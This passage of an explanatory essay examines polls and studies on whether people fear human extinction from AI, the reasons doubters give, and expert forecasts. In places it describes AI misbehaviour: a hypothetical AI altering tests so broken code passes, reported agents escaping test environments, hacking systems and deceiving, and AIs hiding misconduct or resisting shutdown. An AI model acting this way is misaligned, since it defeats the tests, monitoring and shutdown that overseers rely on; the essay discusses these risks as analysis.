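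| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | US adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
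| YouGov | 18 February–1 March 2026 | 2,177 US adult citizens | How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo News, in SmarterArticles | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens | Which of these are "most likely to cause human extinction"? (Choose up to three) | 16% chose robots or AI |

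The table condenses the questions, except for the words in quotation marks. Sampling error cannot explain a range from 16% to 73%, because polls of this size usually have margins of error of two to four percentage points. The news in September may have raised that month's figures, but it cannot explain the gap between 53% for Yahoo and 27% for The Argument, since both polls came earlier. For a change in opinion to explain that gap, belief in extinction would have had to halve within eight months.

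Both polls asked about likelihood, so the difference may come from smaller details. Someone who thinks AI will ruin people's minds and relationships might agree that it will "destroy humanity" without expecting anyone to die. The word "extinct" is harder to read that way. The Argument also polled only registered voters, who are older on average than other adults.

### Concern and likelihood

People can be concerned about an outcome because it is probable or because it would be terrible. Dana might put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and still be very concerned, because she has children. Her brother might put it at 20% and not be concerned, because he expects it to happen long after his death. Dana would score higher than her brother in a poll about concern but lower in a poll about likelihood.

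People's concern about a threat can differ from how likely they think it is. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. An act of God seemed at least somewhat likely to 62% of them, and AI to 44%, but slightly more were concerned about AI (46%) than about an act of God (42%). Some religious people may expect God to end the world without being concerned about it.

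People also report more concern when a pollster names a cause. Early in the same survey, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race for any reason. Later, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. These answers would make no sense as estimates of probability, since nuclear weapons cannot be more likely to end humanity than all causes combined. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, the error Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made when they judged a detailed story about Poland more probable than a simpler one. This effect may also help explain why only 41% were concerned in early 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, even though AI is a technology.

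Quinnipiac's 73% includes many people with mild worries. Only 38% were very concerned, and the other 35% were somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen. A person who thinks extinction is very unlikely could honestly say they were somewhat concerned.

The Politico figure has a similar problem, because one person may call a 1% risk of extinction moderate and another may use the same word for 30%. Counting only people who called the risk significant or almost certain lowers the total from 63% to 37%, which is much closer to The Argument's 27%. Even fewer people clearly dismissed the risk. According to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 22% of people in the Politico poll saw a very small risk or none.

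### The choice of answers

The answers a poll offers can affect its results as much as the question does. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. Days later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people to tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 47% ticked "concerned" while 54% ticked "cautious". Someone slightly uneasy about AI has to call that concern on Quinnipiac's scale but can choose a milder word from YouGov's list.

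Offering a middle option has a similar effect. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Gallup (2026) let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. 52% chose that answer, and 39% said AI did more harm. Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life, so the middle option may not account for the whole difference.

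Some changes to a questionnaire have little effect on the answers. In April 2023, YouGov ran a survey to check a poll of 20,810 adults from earlier that month. Critics suspected that the earlier poll had made people worry by first mentioning superhuman intelligence and an open letter about "profound risks". YouGov removed those questions or moved them to the end, added eight other threats, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned. The answers were stable when YouGov asked about concern, but that does not make them a measure of probability.

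### AI compared with other threats

Far fewer people pick AI when they have to choose between threats. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 55% chose nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of human extinction, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid. AI came fifth with 16%.

A person who left AI out may still think it dangerous, because people could choose at most three threats. But they chose about two on average, so many could have added AI and did not. They may have stopped after naming the threats that came to mind most easily.

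Forcing people to choose can change which party looks more worried. In the August 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. In the Politico poll, however, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk from AI, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. One possible reason is that 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans used one of their three choices on climate change. The polls were also a year apart, so the parties' views may have changed.

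### Polls outside the United States

A pollster can also ask people to name threats themselves. In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. The Existential Risk Observatory had asked people in the Netherlands and the United States a similar question, and about 11% of the Dutch and 7% of the Americans mentioned AI.

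When YouGov showed British people a list in 2023, about 17% chose AI, roughly double the share who named it unprompted in the Rethink Priorities survey. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 38% choosing it from the list and 58% naming it unprompted. Most people in the Rethink Priorities survey gave all three answers, while people usually chose only two from YouGov's list. That would explain why climate change did better without a list, but it makes AI's lower figure without one more striking.

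Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction but find the idea plausible once they see it. Or they may have thought of it but kept quiet because it sounds silly, until they saw it on a pollster's list and realized it was an acceptable answer. This matters for whether the public discounts the risk, because people who have never considered a danger have not rejected it.

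Supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK tended to mention AI most often, although the party had not raised the subject in its manifesto. Rethink Priorities suspects this was because these supporters, like American Republicans, were less likely to use one of their three answers on climate change.

These surveys do not show a large difference between the British, the Dutch and Americans, and they are hard to compare because they used different methods and took place in different years. All of them are from before September 2026. Coleman and colleagues found that Chinese participants gave much higher probabilities than Americans, but these were probabilities of extinction from any cause, not only from AI.

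### Belief without priority

The Argument also asked voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6% included AI. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name AI as one of their top two issues. Political researchers use the term "salience" for an issue's rank among the things people care or vote about.

If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without putting AI in their top two priorities, only about 2% thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is about 7% of the voters who expected extinction. Another 4% of voters put AI in their top two without calling extinction likely, which is about 5% of the remaining 73%. These figures are rough because the percentages are rounded, but they suggest that voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely to make it a priority than other voters.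 Most voters who ranked AI highly must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affect their own lives. He compares it to abortion in the United States, where polls showed that ending the constitutional right was unpopular but did not predict how badly Republicans would do in the 2022 elections after the right ended. Voters cannot react to extinction after the event, so on this view AI would become a priority only after some smaller disaster.

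*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans in which 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Extinction would affect everyone's own life, but people may still think of it as something that happens to society.

The headline of Jain's article goes too far in claiming that these voters "don't care", since someone whose top issues are the cost of living and healthcare may have AI in third place. When pollsters let people call any number of things important, most people include control of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting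 workers, and most said it about the economy and the environment, but they didn't have to choose between these goals.

Quinnipiac did mention a drawback in its September poll, where 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Most people therefore want a policy that would reduce the risk, but few seem likely to choose a candidate because of it, which may matter more to a politician.

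Dana can consistently believe that AI is dangerous, want the government to restrict it, and use it every day, though SmarterArticles describes it as strange that people who expect AI to destroy humanity keep using it. In the Yahoo poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and Dana would not make humanity noticeably safer by writing to her landlord without one.

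### Which danger people have in mind

Someone who tells a pollster that AI threatens human survival may be thinking of people misusing AI rather than AI escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen. A person who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could be very concerned about human survival and still believe that AI will always obey its users.

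Quinnipiac made respondents choose between the two dangers, so the 33% who chose AI acting on its own do not include people who fear both but chose the other. The result is therefore compatible with the CBS poll, in which most Americans worried about AI models that act on their own.

The Yahoo poll also shows that some respondents distinguish losing control of AI from being destroyed by it. While 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 63% thought it was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. At least 10% therefore thought that loss of control was likely but destruction was not. They may expect an existential catastrophe without extinction, or think that an uncontrolled AI would do little harm.

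### A study that found most people unworried

*P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a study by the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, seems to contradict these polls. They conclude that most people disagree with "p(doom) sentiments" and are fairly optimistic about AI (described in Hedrih, March 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). P(doom) is an informal term for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

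Guingrich and Graziano collected their answers in June 2023, almost three years before Hedrih's article. A YouGov poll that April also found no worried majority, with 46% of Americans at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity. Guingrich and Graziano's study conflicts much more with polls from 2025 and 2026 than with those from its own time.

Its questions were also different. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 10% might reject that statement but tell Politico that the risk is moderate. Despite the name p(doom), these answers do not show what probability a person assigns to a takeover.

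The sample was also small and unusual. The researchers paid 402 people aged 18 to 65 through Prolific, a website for online studies, and half of them talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering. People who use such websites are probably more comfortable with technology than most, and in this study participants familiar with technology had more favourable views of AI. But leaving out everyone over 65 should have made the sample more worried, because older Americans were less concerned about AI in YouGov's polls. The study is reasonable evidence that extreme fear of AI was uncommon in mid-2023, but weak evidence of what Americans believed when Hedrih wrote about it.

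### Whether people who use AI worry more

If people discount the risk because they don't know what AI can do, those who use it often should worry more. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%, so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything.

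More recent polls seem to show the opposite. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. A March poll by YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all Americans.

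The results may not conflict, because the 2023 question was about extinction and the 2026 questions were about AI's overall effects. A programmer can expect AI to help the country and still see a real chance that it will kill everyone. The mix of AI users has also changed. In April 2023 regular users were early enthusiasts, who may have read more about the risks than most people. By 2026 most Americans had tried AI, and some of those who still avoided it probably did so because they disliked it.

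Using AI does not necessarily remove worry about it. In August 2026, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

### Why the link with use does not show cause

Age could explain much of the 2023 result. Among Americans under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Suppose everyone belongs to one of these two age groups, and using AI doesn't affect anyone's concern. If 80% of frequent users are under 30, 54% of frequent users will be concerned (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%). If 20% of people who never use AI are under 30, 36% of them will be concerned. Age alone would then produce a gap of 18 percentage points, compared with the actual gap of 26.

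Age cannot explain why non-users in the Annenberg survey were more negative about AI than heavy users. Of people aged 65 or over, 34% had not used AI in the past month, compared with 15% of those under 30, but fewer of the older group were negative about it (30%, compared with 47%). If age explained the difference, non-users would have been less negative than heavy users. The simplest other explanation is that people who expect AI to do harm choose not to use it.

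People's general attitude to science may also influence both their use of AI and their opinion of it. In most of the countries studied in *Conditional Values* (2026), people who believed in the benefits of science and technology viewed AI more favourably. This belief was the strongest predictor of opinions about AI when the researchers combined the countries' data, though its strength varied between countries. Someone who loves new technology might try a chatbot early and think well of it for the same reason, even if using it never changed their mind.

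Pollsters could learn more by following the same people over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 of its respondents in both spring and summer, so it could check whether those who began using AI in between became less negative than similar people who did not. Even then, something else might have changed in their lives, such as a new job that required AI.

### Whether people who know more worry more

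In YouGov's poll from early 2026, people who had ever worked in the technology industry were about as likely as Americans overall to be concerned about a technology ending the human race (43% and 41%). They were slightly more likely to say they were not concerned (51% and 45%), and fewer of them were undecided. But this group could include people who held non-technical jobs or left the industry decades ago, so the comparison is weak evidence about the views of people who build AI.

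Travis M. also found that how much people thought they knew about AI did not predict how concerned they were. That study measured average concern about 16 problems, including misinformation, scams and job losses, rather than fear of extinction specifically. Only ten of its 403 participants called themselves experts. People are also poor judges of their own knowledge. Rutgers found a gap between how much Americans knew about AI and how much they thought they knew. Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge instead, and found that those who scored lower feared AI slightly more.

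Among specialists, by contrast, knowing more about AI can go with more concern or less, depending on which part of the subject they know. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked specialists about ideas from ordinary machine learning and from AI safety. Those who knew least about safety were the least concerned, but the most concerned knew slightly less about machine learning.

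Field's figures for instrumental convergence are hard to reconcile. In his abstract, he reports that 21% of these specialists had heard of it, but in his detailed results 37% knew at least a little about it and the other 63% had at most heard of it. On either figure, most of them did not know much about it.

His survey also shows that the word "concern" is ambiguous, even among specialists. In it, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. They could consistently believe that the danger deserves attention and that others exaggerate it, but a poll with only one of the questions would make them look either worried or skeptical.

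People who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about safety and learn its vocabulary, so Field's results don't show that teaching researchers about AI safety would make them more worried. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which people presumably joined because they took the risk seriously. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people he contacted replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Field also randomly assigned each participant one of several short texts to read, including a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. This is a better way to test whether learning about the risk changes anyone's mind.

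## The reasons doubters give

Polls can show how many people are unconcerned about extinction, but to learn why, researchers have to let them answer in their own words. Rethink Priorities did this in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans had agreed with the statement and 26% had disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the reasons given by people who disagreed.

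The researchers recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, asked whether they agreed with the statement, and asked them to explain their answer briefly. They kept only the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted their explanations into themes, and a second reviewed the sorting. An explanation could fall under several themes. The researchers went only by what people had written, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial that AI could cause extinction.

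| Reason | Share of the 342 | Approximate number of people | One person's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 | "I think there are much more pressing issues than AI" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% | 30 | "AI will always rely on humans" |
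| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% | 17 | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| It is science fiction | 2.9% | 10 | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | 2 | "how it could possibly achieve it without a physical body" |

The 80 people who said they doubted that AI could cause extinction were about 7% of everyone in the survey, and others may have had the same doubt without mentioning it. The 23% figure is therefore not the share of all people who have this doubt, though one reader took it that way. When Rethink Priorities asked directly in an earlier survey, 13% of people put the probability at exactly zero.

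Younger people were more likely to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% of the younger half of the 342, compared with 27.8% of the older half). If age made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance only about three times in a thousand. Rethink Priorities thinks this may be because many of these answers mentioned climate change or other progressive causes. Older people were somewhat more likely to say that AI would not cause extinction (28.4%, compared with 19.1%), but that difference could more easily be due to chance.

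### What newer studies add

The study shows what people thought in 2023. Newer studies have also let people answer in their own words, but they asked different questions. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) asked Americans to rate AI's risks for society and then explain their rating. Only 6% rated the risks as low or very low, too few for Pew to analyse their reasons.

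Of the 57% who rated the risks as high or very high, 17% mainly doubted people's ability to control AI, and 27% feared that AI would make people lazy, less creative or less connected. In another study, in 2023, some people gave human control of AI as a reason not to worry. The two studies cannot show that opinion has changed, because one was about extinction and the other about society in general.

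In April 2026, YouGov had an AI program interview 1,184 Americans about what they would tell the leaders of AI companies. One in five brought up long-term existential risk unprompted. Many also asked companies to keep AI a tool that people control, whereas some of the doubters in 2023 had assumed that people were certain to keep control. The participants do not represent the public, because they had all agreed to chat with an AI.

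The 2023 study is therefore still a useful guide to the reasons doubters give, but not to how many people would give each one today.

### Other problems come first

Some doubters think existing problems should come before existential risk from AI because money and attention are limited. They might say, for example, that a hospital without enough nurses should hire nurses before it prepares for an AI catastrophe. Nuclear weapons already exist and the climate is already warming. One person in the study cited the earth "literally being on fire".

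Governments work on many problems at once, but this argument implies that they deal with them one at a time, starting with the most severe. A city inspects buildings for fire hazards even though heart disease kills far more of its residents. A government deciding where to spend its next million dollars needs to know how much harm the money would prevent, which can be a lot even for a problem that has not hurt anyone yet.

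Some people may also have rejected the statement because they read it as a stronger claim than it made. Rethink Priorities notes that "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war could mean that AI is equally important, that it is in roughly the same class, or only that it belongs somewhere among the risks governments work on. Someone who wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad" would reject the first meaning but might accept the last.

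A good remaining objection is that spending on a risk only helps if someone knows how to reduce it. Dana knows that vaccines work but may doubt that anyone knows how to make advanced AI safe. She could then accept that the danger is real and still prefer to pay for vaccines.

### There is no danger yet

One participant in the study remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Others thought the danger was decades or a century away. They have a sensible argument for waiting, because nobody can design good safety rules for machines that don't exist yet, and trying may waste effort.

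The argument assumes there will be enough time to act later. Suppose dangerous AI is 40 years away, making it safe will take ten years of work, and clear warning signs will appear only five years before the danger. People who wait for the signs will start in year 35 and finish in year 45, five years too late. If the signs appear 15 years before the danger instead, people can start in year 25 and finish with five years to spare.

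Waiting is safe if the warning comes early enough to leave time to prepare. The danger being far away is not enough to make it safe. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people went straight from "AI cannot do this now" to "we need not worry now". Some of them may have expected plenty of warning, but they did not say so.

Doubters can reply that there will probably be plenty of warning, because AI will cause smaller accidents before it can cause a large one. This is a serious argument, which some professional forecasters also make. But the claim that AI is too weak to worry about has held up poorly. In 2023 one person described AI as "just taking information and rewriting it" and thought it might become a concern "in a few years". Within three years, AI agents had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

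### The benefits are too great

Some people gave the benefits of AI as a reason to disagree with the statement. The connection is not obvious, since a cure for cancer does not make extinction less bad. Rethink Priorities found that people who gave this reason meant different things. Some disliked pessimism about AI in general, some thought AI would help humanity survive other dangers, and some expected the good to outweigh the harm.

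The best version of the argument is that safety measures delay AI, and people die whom it could have saved had it arrived sooner. Suppose AI would discover treatments that save ten million lives a year, and delaying it by one year would lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save eight million lives on average, but ten million people would die for lack of the treatments. If the delay lowered the probability by a full percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average.

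The benefits of AI can justify accepting a small risk, at least for someone who counts only people alive today, but they are not evidence that the risk is small. They are a reason to oppose safety measures only when those measures cause delay, and a rule requiring companies to test their systems for dangerous abilities might cause little.

### AI won't kill everyone

Many of the 80 people who denied that AI would cause extinction gave no reason, but there are reasons they could have given. More than eight billion people are spread across every continent, some of them on remote islands. A pandemic or a war that killed nearly all of them could still leave enough survivors to rebuild.

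That is a good argument against extinction from a single accident. It is weaker against an AI that keeps pursuing its goals after the first disaster, because such an AI could look for survivors or take the land and energy they need. The argument also does not rule out people surviving but permanently losing control, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

Several people who gave this reason were worried about other harms. One thought governments using AI against their own people were a much greater danger than AI acting on its own. Someone with that view might support strict rules for AI but reject any statement that mentions extinction.

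Only ten people dismissed the risk as science fiction. This surprised a reader involved in efforts to reduce the risk, who had often heard others in that community worry about sounding like science fiction. One of the ten correctly wrote that a popular topic in fiction is not therefore "likely to be reality", but being popular in fiction doesn't make something unlikely either. Novelists wrote about trips to the Moon long before anyone went there. Films also seem to play a small part in how people now think of AI. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 8% of adults said that robots and science fiction were the first kind of technology they associated with AI, compared with 29% for chatbots.

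### It only does what programmers tell it to do

Several people thought AI could not become dangerous because humans program it. One wrote, "It will only do as programed." This describes most software reasonably well. A payroll program follows rules that a programmer wrote, and if it pays someone twice, a programmer can find the faulty rule and fix it.

To make a chatbot, developers start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers. A training program shows the network a piece of text, has it predict the next word, and changes the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely. After a huge number of repetitions, the network can write. The developers then give it tasks, score its attempts, and change the numbers again to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Programmers write the instructions for adjusting the numbers, but nobody writes the rules that the network ends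 up following, and nobody can simply read those rules off the numbers.

The network learns whatever scores well, which may not be what the developers wanted. Suppose they train an AI to repair software and give it a point whenever the program passes a set of tests. The AI might learn to earn the point by repairing programs, or by changing the tests so that broken programs pass.

Many Americans do not know how AI is trained. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults how AI learns to write. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an essay analysing their data, reports that 33% thought programmers had written down rules for it, while 39% correctly answered that it had read huge amounts of text. 45% thought AI answers a question by looking up the exact answer in a database, and only 28% knew that it predicts likely words. Someone who imagines a database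 will find it hard to see how AI could do anything its makers had not planned.

Correcting this mistake does not prove that AI is dangerous. Training gives developers a lot of influence, and chatbots mostly do what people ask. One person in the study argued that because companies have stopped AI from producing illegal or sexual content, they must be able to control "exactly what it does". That is evidence that companies can make some kinds of behaviour rare, but it does not show that they have such exact control, or that their methods will still work on an AI that understands its task better than the people scoring it.

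### Someone can switch it off

Another person, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, asked why people could not just shut off the computer running it. The question is fair because AI needs electricity and expensive chips, people own both, and no program can stop an engineer from pulling out a cable.

This is a judgement about control difficulty, which depends on more than whether someone can pull out the cable. Somebody has to notice that the AI is misbehaving, which is harder if the AI hides what it is doing. The people in charge have to know every computer it is running on and be willing to accept the consequences of switching it off. If Dana's hospital used an AI to manage its medicines, staff and operating theatres, switching it off could endanger patients, so the managers might wait until they were certain that something was wrong.

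In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters. These incidents show that it can be difficult to keep an AI on the intended computers, but they don't show that anyone has lost control of one for good. The companies did find out what their agents had done, which people must do before they can switch an AI off.

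One of these incidents made some doubters less confident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August that reacted to a script about the dangers of AI. In the first round, the script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, and conservatives in particular were not convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the second round, the script described how an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and practised deception. Most participants had never heard of this, and many were horrified.

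What had seemed like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script and was looking for messages that would build support for regulation, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

AI experts also disagree about whether we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Field surveyed 111 specialists about common objections taken from interviews with AI experts, and 35% agreed that we can. Among those who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, only 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. This may be because people who are already worried are more likely to study safety.

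### It has no feelings, and no body

One person wrote that "it seems unlikely for AI to have a reason to take over" because AI does not experience emotion. People who seize power usually want something, such as wealth, revenge or safety, so a machine that is never greedy or afraid would seem to have no motive.

A system can pursue a goal without feeling anything about it. A navigation app, for example, finds another route when police close a road. If a much more capable system were pursuing a goal and people were about to stop it, it could likewise look for a way around them.

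A person can therefore know that AI lacks emotions and still misjudge how dangerous it is. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, many Americans correctly said that AI cannot experience genuine emotions. Just under half correctly judged whether it can deceive people, and even fewer correctly judged whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

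AI's lack of feelings is still relevant, because evolution gave animals a fear of death and nothing comparable happened to AI. An AI will resist being switched off only if training has led it to pursue some goal persistently enough for a shutdown to get in the way, and critics can reasonably doubt that training will do this. Among Field's specialists, 37% expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, while 51% thought that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

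Two people in the Rethink Priorities study mentioned that AI has no body. An AI can do harm without one by breaking into computers, sending money and persuading people to do things for it. But it would need something like a body to manage without us, because power stations need maintenance and chip factories need workers. An AI that killed everyone before there were capable robots would soon lose its electricity. Robots are still clumsy, so this is a decent argument against extinction in the next few years from an AI that plans ahead. It is a weaker argument against the risk from an AI that is willing to wait, or from people who use AI to make a weapon.

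### What informed critics say

The computer scientist Andrew Ng has taught AI to very many students, so his doubts don't come from mistaking a chatbot for a database. In *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), a letter to his readers a week after the Center for AI Safety's statement, he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He listed bias, inaccurate answers, lost jobs and concentrated power as real risks, but expected AI to do far more good than harm.

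If an expert cannot see how something could happen, that is evidence that it will not, since experts usually spot dangers that others miss. It is weaker evidence when the danger comes from something cleverer than the expert. A weak chess player cannot see how a grandmaster will win, but should expect to lose. Ng could answer that this comparison assumes an opponent, and that people must first show that AI would be one. The disagreement is then about whether training produces systems with harmful goals, which is also roughly the disagreement with the people who wrote that AI has no feelings.

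Ng also found merit in the argument that every new technology causes a moral panic. People once feared that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. But he acknowledged that, unlike those earlier fears, the fear of AI was shared by prominent scientists. He respected several of them, so he promised to keep an open mind and to ask worried people to explain their reasoning.

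Other researchers accept that the risk deserves study but reject the priority given to it. Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie, who work with the Montreal AI institute Mila, argued in 2023 that an AI acting on its own was unlikely to cause human extinction soon. They also worried that talk of extinction would distract politicians from present harms. Richards expected that a politician who heard a long list of AI's dangers would remember extinction and forget that biased software should not decide who gets a mortgage.

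This reason resembles the one lay people give most often, that other problems matter more, but it is better supported. When asked why they favoured acting early on climate change and not on AI, the three researchers said that scientists understand how greenhouse gases will cause harm and know that the remedy is to emit less. With AI, they said, experts disagree about the harm and about whether pausing development would help. Richards compared current knowledge about AI to climate science in the 1970s. He said he would make AI safety a priority if the evidence became as strong as the climate evidence was by about 2000.

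Richards's comparison with climate change has the same weakness as the "not yet" argument. In 2000, the world still had time to limit warming because the climate changes over decades. If AI improves much faster than that, the evidence may become clear only when little time remains. Richards answered that limiting industry too early would have deprived people of most of its benefits. Whether it is worse to act too early or too late depends on how much warning there will be, which neither side can know.

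It is also unclear whether worry about extinction displaces other worries. In the October 2026 poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control, so ordinary people can evidently care about both. Richards, though, was talking about politicians, who have to choose what to put in a law.

Most AI researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI acting on its own. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed answers from the University College London survey of summer 2024. Of the 3,718 people who named their greatest worry, 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% the effect on jobs. One respondent was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself"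 but about people using much stupider systems for their own benefit.

Experts' reasons for doubt are not always better than the public's. In Field's survey, 42% of experts agreed that AI able to outdo the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Rethink Priorities heard a similar reason from 74 members of the public.

### Whether these are the real reasons

People do not always know why they believe something. Dana might find the idea of extinction absurd the moment she hears it. If a researcher then asked her why, she might sincerely mention the off switch because it was the first sensible reason she thought of. Rebutting that reason would not change her mind, because her doubt never depended on it. The psychological habits that might produce this immediate doubt do not appear in the table, since hardly anyone would write that they had underestimated exponential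 growth.

Rethink Priorities acknowledges this problem and adds that a person may have several reasons but write down only one. The explanations were short, the researchers could not ask follow-up questions, and they did not weight the sample to represent the country.

The wording of the statement also influenced the answers. It mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, and many people replied that AI was not as bad as either. If people had been asked only whether governments should work to reduce the risk, fewer might have mentioned other priorities, and "not yet" or "not extinction" might have been the most common reason. Readers of the study also suspected that leaving out climate change had annoyed people on the left, though one thought that including it would have annoyed people on the right.

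Small changes in wording can matter even to an expert. Richards said he would have supported the Center for AI Safety's statement if it had called extinction from AI something that "researchers need to consider". He would have disagreed with the actual wording, although he was glad someone was working on the problem.

Researchers could test which reasons matter by replying to them. They could ask doubters for their main reason, give a randomly chosen half of them a good reply to it, and then ask everyone again about the risk. People who doubted the risk because they thought AI could be switched off should become more worried when they learn how that might fail, but those who gave a reason only because they were asked for one will probably think of another.

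## Numerical forecasts by the public, experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates of the risk from AI from the public, AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters gave the lowest estimates and AI experts the highest, with the public in between. If people doubted the risk because they know little about the subject or are bad at judging probabilities, the public's estimates should have been the lowest.

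### The 2022 tournament

The Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Williams, who wrote about the results with the Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants. The experts studied AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree on good estimates.

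Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, described the four-stage procedure in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
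3. The organisers combined the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and made final changes.

Participants wrote more than five million words to explain their forecasts. Teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions so that everyone would be arguing about the same thing. They defined a catastrophe, for instance, as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

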